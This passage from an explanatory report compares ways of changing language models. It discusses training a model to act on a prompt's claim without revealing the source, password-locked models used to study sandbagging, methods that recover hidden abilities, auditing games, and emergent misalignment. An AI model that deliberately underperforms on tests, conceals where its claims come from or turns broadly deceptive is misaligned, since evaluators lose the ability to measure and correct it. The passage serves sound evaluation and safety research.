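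A response counted as a success only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. On estimates and indirect implications, the trained model did almost as well as models trained separately on each claim, except for events after its knowledge cutoff. It was weaker on practical tasks, where it cited the prompt more often, and it abandoned the claim more easily when challenged.

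The original model scores so low largely because its output attributes the claim to a source. That is a failure when researchers want a convincing false belief, but most users would want this attribution from a model working with updated documents.

Sutradhar and Roger then used RL to penalise any mention of the prompt, which raised the scores further. They note that this may have taught the model to hide the source without believing the claim any more deeply. They also searched a readout of the model's activations for words such as "false" and "incorrect". These words were rare when the trained model answered based on a false claim between the markers, and much more common in the original model. This suggests that the trained model wasn't silently rejecting the claim, though the evidence is only indirect.

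### Why an edit is not a skill

For now, direct editing suits a few short facts in a model that can reason from them in its answers, provided that someone also checks what else the model says about the same subjects. Putting the fact in the prompt, when possible, is more accurate. Editing is also useful for research on how models store facts. Meng and colleagues developed ROME for that purpose, not as a practical way to update a model on a large scale.

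The method is poorly suited to teaching skills because each edit needs a known value for its key. A fact has the same answer however it is worded, but a skill requires different outputs for inputs that nobody has listed. For example, an edit might make a model complete "17 + 25 =" with 42. If "17 + 26 =" has a similar key, the edit also pushes its answer towards 42, when it should be 43. Editing in more sums would store more answers without teaching the model how to add.

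Training 13 parameters was enough to improve a model's mathematics, so the size of the change is not the main obstacle to editing in a skill. But RL had to search for those parameters' values, and ROME's formula offers no way to calculate such values from a description of a skill. Meng and colleagues tested only factual associations, not logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and the later comparisons described here also edited facts. When an edited model answers a multi-hop question correctly, the edit supplies one of the facts, but the model could already combine facts.

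## Recovering capabilities that training has hidden

An attempt to bring out an ability is harder to score than a knowledge edit, where the researcher knows what the model should answer afterwards. If a method raises a model's accuracy from 20% to 50%, it may have brought out all of the model's ability or only half of it. Password-locked models, which show an ability only when a set phrase is in the prompt, avoid this problem. Researchers can measure the model's score with the password, then test how much of that score a method can recover without the password.

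Safety researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test *sandbagging*, and they use password-locked models as stand-ins for models that sandbag.

### One good answer can be enough

Greenblatt and Roger introduced password-locked models in 2024. They fine-tuned open models with 7 billion parameters to give a strong answer to each problem when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model, in most cases Pythia-1B, when it didn't. The locked abilities were programming, competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

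The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without the password. On tasks with long answers, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples. Each MMLU answer is one of four letters and conveys at most two bits, so a few hundred answers may contain no more information than a page of code.

After training on 512 answers from one locked area, such as a single category of mathematics problems, the models usually recovered their performance in the other locked areas too, even when each area had its own password. Training on examples from an area that had played no part in the locking was not very effective.

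The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, which were often wrong, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their real level, however many answers they saw. Greenblatt and Roger point out that this weakens safety evaluations that fine-tune a new model on an older model's answers, as one evaluation of Claude 3 did.

A tester who lacks good examples but can recognise a correct answer can try RL. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 attempts from each round. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining bugs, but worked much less well on mathematics. There the model was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solves such problems, so RL had few correct attempts to reward.

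Locks that researchers add by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and Roger tested this with small transformers of 18 million parameters, which learned to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that received it later, but the number was still small.

### Prompting and steering against the same locks

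In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with methods that don't change the weights, using two kinds of models trained to hide abilities. Prompting brought out the hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but steering did not. On a code-generation task, only fine-tuning worked on the kind of model that was harder to unlock. Combining methods seemed to help, and the researchers recommended fine-tuning whenever possible.

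Prompting may have succeeded mainly because the locks were weak against it. Greenblatt and Roger warn that their models are a poor test of prompting methods, because they did not try especially hard to make the locks resist clever prompts.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the test harder by adding an opponent. One team trained five models: two versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that underperformed on certain tests, and three harmless models with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team used transcripts, prompts and probes to try to identify the underperforming models. It classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly identified all three harmless models as underperforming.

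The second team then received permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer from the test they were underperforming on restored the full performance of both locked models, much as in Greenblatt and Roger's experiments with far smaller models. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a different test helped only if the model was underperforming on that test as well.

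### Setting an activation to its unlocked value

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, overturned much of the verdict on steering. They recorded activations from about 40 pairs of prompts, with and without the password, and found the direction v from the locked average to the unlocked one. An ordinary steering vector comes from the same kind of subtraction, but steering adds a fixed amount to the activation h. *Reference grafting* replaces the activation's position along v:

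h − (h·v)v + t·v.

Here v has length 1, h·v is the current position along v, and t is the average position in the unlocked state. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the locked position was about −28 and the unlocked position +68. Grafting sets every activation's position to +68, whether it started at −28 or −10.

Accuracy stayed at the locked level for much of the way between these two values, climbed steeply around 61% of the way, at about +31, and then levelled off. Adding 40 to an activation at −28 brings it only to +12, which is below this threshold and has almost no effect. A tester who tried only modest strengths would conclude that steering doesn't work. Adding 96 should bring the average activation to its unlocked value, but the comparison across eleven models did not include adding a vector, so it doesn't show whether a well-chosen one would have been enough.

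Setting the position to zero, a common way to remove a behaviour, can fail for the same reason. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, zero is only 29% of the way from the locked position to the unlocked one. The table shows the gap recovered on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, for six of the eleven models.

| Model | Grafting | Fine-tuning | Position set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 102% | 34% |
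| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 100% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 101% | 101% | 77% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 92% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98% | 90% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 101% |

Grafting recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap on all eleven models, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The method also worked on locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. It recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two versions of Mistral-7B, but only 44% on Gemma-2-9B.

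These multiple-choice locks are easier to undo than the scores make them appear. With Qwen2.5-32B, the gap was 98 percentage points, so the locked model answered at most 2% of questions correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing. A model can be wrong that consistently only if it can identify the right answer. The edit therefore only had to reverse a choice between answers, a kind of change that works well with a single direction.

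Code generation is a better test because on this task the locked models had learned to imitate a weaker model's programs. Grafting recovered 92% to 105% of the gap on three models specialised for code. On Qwen3-4B, a general model, it recovered 39%, and the same edit lowered the model's score with the password by 22 percentage points.

### Correct answers in place of honest examples

Grafting only works with activations recorded while the model is showing its ability. Someone with the password can record these activations, but could also just put the password in the prompt.

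Grafting needs only a few such examples, and they don't have to come from the task of interest. Two to five pairs were enough to find the direction. Recordings made on school science questions recovered about 90% of the gap on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, while a reference made without the password recovered only about 28%. But the examples must involve the same kind of hiding. A direction taken from models instructed to answer wrongly recovered almost nothing in password-locked models.

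Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*, removed the need for these recordings by using questions with known answers:

1. For each question, they set a target in which the correct letter's score is 5 above the highest wrong one. This makes it about 148 times as probable as its nearest rival.
2. They calculated how the scores for all the questions respond to small changes in the activations at one layer.
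3. In 40 small steps, they built up one vector that moves all the scores towards their targets, using only the five directions with the largest effect at each step.
4. They added this vector to the locked activations and used the result in place of the unlocked recordings in a graft.

They tested the method on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model had one version with instructions to answer wrongly and another with a password lock. Using 40 labelled questions, the method raised average accuracy on new questions from 0.05 to 0.85. Fine-tuning a LoRA on the same labels reached 0.88, and the unlocked models scored 0.92. Forty labels, each one of four letters, contain at most 80 bits, which is far too little to teach a model school science, so the knowledge must already have been in the models.

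The results differ greatly between models, which the averages don't show. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the six models, with Activation Flow first in each pair and fine-tuning second.

| Model and lock | Locked | 4 labels | 10 labels | 40 labels | Unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, instruction | 14 | 83 / 84 | 91 / 90 | 92 / 92 | 93 |
| Llama-3-8B, password | 2 | 78 / 57 | 81 / 82 | 88 / 91 | 89 |
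| Mistral-7B, instruction | 6 | 54 / 71 | 60 / 84 | 69 / 88 | 88 |
| Mistral-7B, password | 2 | 31 / 20 | 46 / 30 | 72 / 70 | 91 |

Fitting the labelled questions more closely made the method worse on new ones. A version that used every direction instead of the top five scored 0.92 on its 40 labelled questions but 0.61 on new questions.

The directions that Activation Flow found were nearly at right angles to those from real recordings of the unlocked model. On the password-locked Mistral-7B, a graft at one layer based on real recordings left accuracy at 2%, while Activation Flow reached 72%. Very different edits can therefore unlock the same model, and finding one that works doesn't show how the lock operates.

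Activation Flow offers an evaluator a modest practical gain over fine-tuning. It needs correct answers and access to the model's internals, and anyone with both can usually fine-tune. Its main advantages are that it leaves the weights unchanged and makes only a small edit. For Qwen2.5-7B, the edit consists of 3,584 numbers, compared with 10.1 million in the LoRA.

### Where the edit has to act

A graft can also fail because it acts at the wrong layer. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) built 48 locked models from the same three originals. In 33 of them, the lock was an instruction to answer wrongly, a password, or RL that rewarded wrong answers on prompts marked as evaluations. A graft at a single layer recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 of the 33, with a median of 96%.

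In a locked model, early layers write a "sandbag" signal into the activations, and a later layer reads it and produces the answer. Removing the signal works only after the last layer that writes it and before the answer is settled. In one locked Llama-3-8B, the signal was written most strongly at layer 15 and the answer settled near layer 22. A graft worked at any layer from 11 to 19.

The two stages can also overlap. In one Qwen model trained with RL, layers were still writing the signal after the answer had begun to settle. Grafting one layer recovered 44% of the gap, and grafting five recovered 76%. In one Mistral model, both stages were spread over about fifteen layers, and even grafting every layer in the tested range recovered only 16%.

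The password-locked models also did not require the exact password. The researchers stored the data that the password produces in the model's attention layers and supplied it to prompts without the password. This restored full accuracy, as did data from a wrong password in the same format. Supplying this data is equivalent to putting the corresponding text in the prompt, so a tester who guessed the password's general form could have unlocked these models by prompting.

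Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. In four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters, they counted two heads as connected if their outputs varied together across questions, and sorted the heads into closely connected groups. When a prompt encouraged the model to answer wrongly, the heads within each group had fewer connections to each other. Switching off the heads that lost the most connections recovered part of the model's ability, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the model was answering honestly.

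They then used correct answers to train a small correction to the selected heads. This correction beat noise injection and the fine-tuning methods they tried in all twelve comparisons (four models on three tests), though sometimes by less than a percentage point. They also tested it on two password-locked Mistral models released by Hofstätter and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

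| Method | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.2 | 21.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 |
| Trained correction to selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 |

Putting five worked examples in the prompt did about as well as the best trained method on one model and better on the other. This agrees with Hofstätter and colleagues' finding that prompting works on multiple-choice questions. The poor results for fine-tuning conflict with those of Le and colleagues. One possible reason is that the study used too little training data, sometimes only four or sixteen examples, while Greenblatt and Roger needed a few hundred for MMLU.

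Reference grafting mostly fails against a more robust form of hiding. Fine-tuning also failed against it in Le and colleagues' tests, though not in every study.

### What an evaluator may conclude

Redwood Research treats elicitation as a way to set an upper limit on how well a deployed model could do something dangerous. If a model still scores low after fine-tuning, the evaluator has to show three things before treating that score as a limit: that any underperformance on the test would also have occurred on the training examples, that training penalised it, and that training then removed it.

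The argument can fail on any of these points. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model holds back on only one task, and that task is in the test half, the model is never trained on a task where it holds back. Greenblatt and Roger's results are encouraging because unlocking spread from one area to another. But in the auditing game, training on other tests failed when models underperformed selectively.

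Training on examples penalises underperformance only if the examples are at least as good as what the model can do. Human experts may not be able to provide such examples for a model that exceeds them, or that works best in a different way. Redwood Research mentions AI agents that checked their score about eight times as often as human experts on the same research tasks. An agent trained to copy the humans might do worse. RL doesn't need examples, but a model could in theory avoid trying its best strategies, and then training could not reward them.

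The auditing game also weakens the alternative argument that the model isn't hiding anything, for instance because its scores fit the trend set by earlier models. The underperforming models that were hardest to detect had been trained on the outputs of a real weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural.

All of this assumes that artificial locks resemble the ways ordinary models fall short, which Greenblatt and Roger give reasons to doubt. Their locks depend on a simple condition, the presence of a password, whereas real hiding could depend on the context in more complicated ways. For most tasks, they also trained the model to do the task well before or while locking it, whereas an ordinary model may have an ability that nobody has developed. Even if one example is enough to switch on a practised ability, it may not be enough to bring out an undeveloped one.

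*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how well interpretability methods work on purpose-built test models depends strongly on how those models were trained. Le and colleagues saw something similar when they used RL to make models fail in freely written answers instead of single-letter ones. In three of four runs, no graft recovered the ability without damaging the writing.

Redwood Research argues that the exact mechanism matters less if a method works against many different kinds of hiding. Fine-tuning has passed several tests of this kind, but in each case researchers had set out to make the model underperform. Kane and colleagues trained a small share of the parameters and found behaviours that nobody had planted, but those were tendencies, not hidden abilities. Stress tests also can't cover an ability that nobody knows how to unlock, because researchers don't know what score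 the method should recover.

A rise in score after training on a few examples can show that the model already had the ability. It is much weaker evidence that the model was hiding the ability on purpose, because harmless models can improve in the same way. If the score stays low after training on good examples from the same test, a simple password-style lock is unlikely, but an undeveloped ability is still possible.

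Many outside evaluators can't run this kind of test. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that they often lack permission to train the model, and that for messy, open-ended tasks nobody may be able to write a perfect example. Evaluators who can only prompt the model and read its answers can report the best performance they saw, but they have little basis for calling it the model's limit.

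## Choosing between routes that both work: cost, side effects and reversibility

If a long prompt and a fine-tuned model answer a company's questions equally well, the company has to choose between them on other grounds. Ostermann and colleagues compare methods on eight criteria: reliability, generalisation, specificity (changing only what one meant to change), compute efficiency, data efficiency, composability (how well the change combines with others), usability and reversibility. Running cost, specificity, composability and reversibility usually decide such a choice. The eight criteria don't cover whether a provider permits the method at all, which can rule out a route before any comparison.

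### When training pays for itself

Fine-tuning has a one-time cost but can save money on every call by shortening the prompt. Suppose training costs $500 and lets a developer drop 4,000 tokens of instructions and examples from each prompt. If prompt tokens cost $0.50 per million, each call costs $0.002 less, and the training pays for itself after 250,000 calls.

Prompt caching moves that point considerably. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when later calls reuse it. Anthropic charges 10% of the normal input price for reuse on most Claude models, 5% on Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.2. Storage costs 125% of the normal input price for five minutes, or 200% for an hour. The table applies these rates to the same 4,000 tokens.

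| Price of the 4,000 tokens | Saved per call by training | Calls needed to recover $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | $0.002 | 250,000 |
| 10% on every call | $0.0002 | 2.5 million |
| 5% on every call | $0.0001 | 5 million |
| 2.5% on every call | $0.00005 | 10 million |
| 10% on nine calls in ten, 125% on the tenth | $0.00043 | 1.2 million |

Caching only helps when calls come close together. If every call arrives after the stored text has expired, the developer pays 125% of the normal price each time and would pay less without caching.

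Training may never recover its cost if the fine-tuned model is more expensive to run. Suppose each request contains 1,000 tokens besides the long prompt, and the fine-tuned model charges 50% more for them. That adds $0.00025 per call, which is more than the $0.0002 saved by removing the long prompt if caching has already cut its price to 10% of the normal rate.

The $500 may also have to be spent again, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base models. The April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 shuts down in January 2027, after 21 months. Recovering the $500 in that time would take about 390 calls a day at the full prompt price, or 3,900 if cached prompts are billed at 10% of that price.

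Training can more easily beat repeated sampling on cost. A model that is right in 10% of attempts needs 22 attempts and a perfect checker to reach 90%. If each answer has 1,000 tokens at $2 per million, the 21 extra answers cost $0.042 per question. A $500 training run that reached 90% with one answer would pay for itself after about 12,000 questions. Caching hardly reduces the cost of sampling, because that cost comes from the text the model writes.

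The user can cut the cost of sampling by stopping at the first answer that passes the checker. That takes nine attempts on average and raises the break-even point to about 31,000 questions. But the attempts then have to run one after another, while 22 parallel attempts take only as long as the slowest. RL would probably cost far more than $500, which would raise the break-even point in proportion.

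### What fine-tuning makes a model forget

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so training on chemistry can make it worse at writing code. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind *catastrophic forgetting*.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that RL harmed a model's existing abilities much less than supervised fine-tuning did. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on six unrelated tests hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but lowered the unrelated scores much more.

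Their explanation is that RL ends up closer to the original model. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log2(p0/p) over the original model's answers. Here p0 and p are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models assign to each answer. Suppose a question has two acceptable styles of answer, A and B.

| | Style A | Style B | Wrong | Divergence |
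|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0 bits |
| Fine-tuned, same balance of styles | 67.5% | 22.5% | 10% | 1.1 bits |
| Fine-tuned on examples in style B | 1% | 89% | 10% | 2.7 bits |

Both fine-tuned models are right 90% of the time, but the second has moved much further from the original model. RL tends to produce the smaller change because it rewards correct answers the model already writes. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards whatever style the examples have.

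The divergence on the new task alone predicted how much the models forgot. A simple curve accounted for 96% of the variation in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. In the classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues could also work out which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, so RL's advantage comes from how close the trained model ends up to the original.

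*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, November 2026) showed that much of the forgetting blamed on supervised fine-tuning comes from the choice of settings. On a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-7B, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced performance on the new task by 1 percentage point and preserved 9 points on older abilities.

They then chose settings by adding the gain on the new task to the change in the average score across nine older abilities. They compared supervised fine-tuning with *self-distillation*, in which the model writes its own answers and learns to imitate a copy of itself that can see the worked example. The table gives percentage points gained on the new task and lost on the older abilities.

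| New task | Supervised: gained | Supervised: lost | Self-distillation: gained | Self-distillation: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

When settings were chosen for the science score alone, supervised fine-tuning gained another 2.2 points on science and lost another 7.1 elsewhere. Good settings don't always solve the problem. On the bar exam, with at most 3 points of forgetting allowed, supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 18.5.

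These results weaken the case that a model must learn from its own attempts to avoid forgetting. They don't contradict the link between forgetting and divergence, because a lower learning rate may work by keeping the model's answers close to the original ones. Poor settings can't explain all of the earlier result either, since Shenfeld and colleagues also tried many settings, though on a smaller model.

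Most of the decline was in tasks where the model writes its answer, such as code, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. Multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable, so a developer who checks only those could miss the damage. Neither the training loss nor the size of the weight change indicated the damage.

### Narrow training, broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects absent from the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without disclosing that it was insecure. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code did not, nor did models trained on insecure code that the prompts had requested for teaching. The effect is called *emergent misalignment*, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026)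 describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, including training just a single rank-1 adapter.

The teaching control suggests that the models learned something about the intent behind the code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a few directions in the activations that exist before fine-tuning. Removing those directions throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. If this account is right, fine-tuning brought out a disposition the model already had.

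Other evidence fits this account. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted how badly a model would behave on particular questions from its activations before the narrow training. *Follow the Gradient* also cites an argument that the general disposition fits the training data better and is more stable than a rule limited to the narrow task, so training tends to settle on it. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, from November 2026, calls the cause contested and warns that common measures don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

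Few developers would deliberately train on insecure code, but *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) cites evidence that harmless examples also weaken safety training, though to a lesser degree. Mixing in good data or training on it afterwards may only hide the problem. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes models that passed general tests after such training but still misbehaved on prompts resembling the original training data.

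### Ability lost under steering

Steering doesn't change the weights, but it can do as much damage as changing them while it is on. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, Goodfire's tool for turning a description such as "be funny" into changes to sparse-autoencoder features. They applied 14 such descriptions to 171 MMLU questions, and a judge model gave the answers separate scores out of 5 for the behaviour and for coherence.

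| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1 |
| Prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2 |
| Steering | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3 |
| Prompt and steering | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, unchanged | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5 |
| Prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9 |
| Steering | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4 |
| Prompt and steering | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0 |

Steering the smaller model to be "educational" cut its accuracy to 24.7%, about the same as guessing. Some of the loss comes from answers too garbled to score, because Sprejer and colleagues marked any answer without the required tag as wrong. Auto Steer sets the steering strength itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether gentler steering would have preserved more accuracy.

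*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) varied the strength of steering vectors made from averaged differences. It tested seven behaviours, each steered in both directions, on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for a total of 56 combinations. For each combination, Raj chose the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping the loss on three multiple-choice tests within a fixed limit, even at the pessimistic end of the margin of error. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions.

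| Loss allowed | Combinations with a usable strength | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The strict budget may look worse than it is, because with 1,500 questions or fewer per test, a harmless setting can fail by chance. The results on tests that weren't used to choose the steering strength are more worrying. At the settings for the 3-point budget, GSM8K accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points. That figure is rough, since Raj used only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6% on average, and rose most where the steering was strongest.

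*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using concepts chosen the same way as those in AxBench. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the steering. On both models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt also did more damage overall. The table shows changes in scores for the 2-billion-parameter model on English prompts, with each quality scored out of 2.

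| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Trained low-rank change to activations (LoReFT) | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Token-by-token steering, every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Some loss of relevance is unavoidable, since mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge makes a recipe less relevant. This doesn't fully explain the loss from the difference of averages, which was nearly as large as LoRA's for less than a third of the effect. On prompts in four other languages, that loss grew from 0.27 to 0.61, while the loss from prompting grew from 0.11 to 0.20. Weak steering sometimes improved other scores slightly, so steering doesn't necessarily do damage at every strength.

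### Who can use each route

Someone who can only send text to a model and read the reply is limited to prompting and sampling. Fine-tuning requires either access to the weights or a provider that runs the training, and providers now differ widely in what they offer.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. Organisations that had never used it lost access in May 2026, and those that had stopped using their fine-tuned models lost it in July. The remaining customers won't be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until their base models retire, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is 14 January 2027.

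Google Cloud still offers supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences and reinforcement learning for Gemini models. It advises customers to find the best prompt first and fine-tune only if that isn't enough. *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, from Google Cloud, uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example. Customers can adjust the learning rate, which affects how much the model forgets during tuning.

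AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists none of Anthropic's current models. The only Claude model it includes is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) describes the addition of more open models to another Amazon service, including gpt-oss-120b and Qwen2.5 72B.

In practice, many developers choose between prompting one of the strongest closed models and fine-tuning a different model that is older or open. If both are equally accurate today, one advantage of the prompt is that it may carry over to a successor, as GEPA's prompts for Qwen3-8B did to GPT-4.1 Mini, while a LoRA fits only the model it was trained on. An advantage of open weights is that no provider can retire a model that the developer runs.

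### Switching changes off and combining them

A developer can choose for each request whether to include a prompt or apply a steering vector, and can also switch the vector on or off partway through an answer. Ostermann and colleagues class full fine-tuning as hard to reverse. Anyone who kept the original weights can go back to them, but serving both versions means storing two complete models, which takes an extra 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each. A LoRA with 10 million parameters takes up 20 megabytes, and the software can apply it to some requests and not others, unless someone has merged it into the weights.

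Retraining a model to remove a change is less dependable than removing the adapter. One example is the misaligned models that passed general tests after further training on good data. The persona study also found that editing the weights afterwards left the disposition in place.

Prompts are the easiest changes to combine because a developer can add another instruction, though instructions can conflict. Ostermann and colleagues note that combining several LoRAs cleanly is still difficult, as it was with the document adapters.

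Combining steering with a prompt has unpredictable effects. In Sprejer and colleagues' tests, adding a prompt made the smaller Llama model express the target behaviour more strongly than steering alone did, but made the larger one express it less strongly. Steering one behaviour can also affect others, and the similarity between their steering vectors is a poor predictor of this. Across 1,176 measurements, Raj found a correlation of only 0.29 between the similarity of two vectors' directions and the effect of steering one behaviour on the other.

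Fine-tuning a model on a second task can preserve what it learned from the first if the settings are gentle enough. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on science questions and then on tool use. With aggressive settings in the second stage, the model scored 64% on tool use but lost much of what it had learned about science. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, it learned both. But the developer can't later remove the science training and keep the tool use, as they could with separate adapters.

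### What to measure before and after a change

Run each of these on the original model and the changed one, with the same prompts, token limits and number of attempts.

- **The target task**, on questions that played no part in choosing the prompt, the steering strength or the training settings.
- **The full cost of a correct answer**, including extra attempts, the checker, longer answers and the share of calls that reuse a cached prompt.
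- **General ability**, including tasks with written answers. Joshi and colleagues found that three tests, covering knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (MATH) and refusal of harmful requests (WildGuardTest), led to the same choice of settings as all nine abilities.
- **At least one ability that nobody used for tuning**, since Raj's vectors stayed within budget on the protected tests and still did harm elsewhere.
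- **Behaviour on ordinary prompts and on prompts that resemble the training data**, in every language that users write in.
- **The margin of error.** At 80% accuracy, a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.3 points, too large to confirm that a model has lost less than one point.
- **The original scores again, with the change switched off.**
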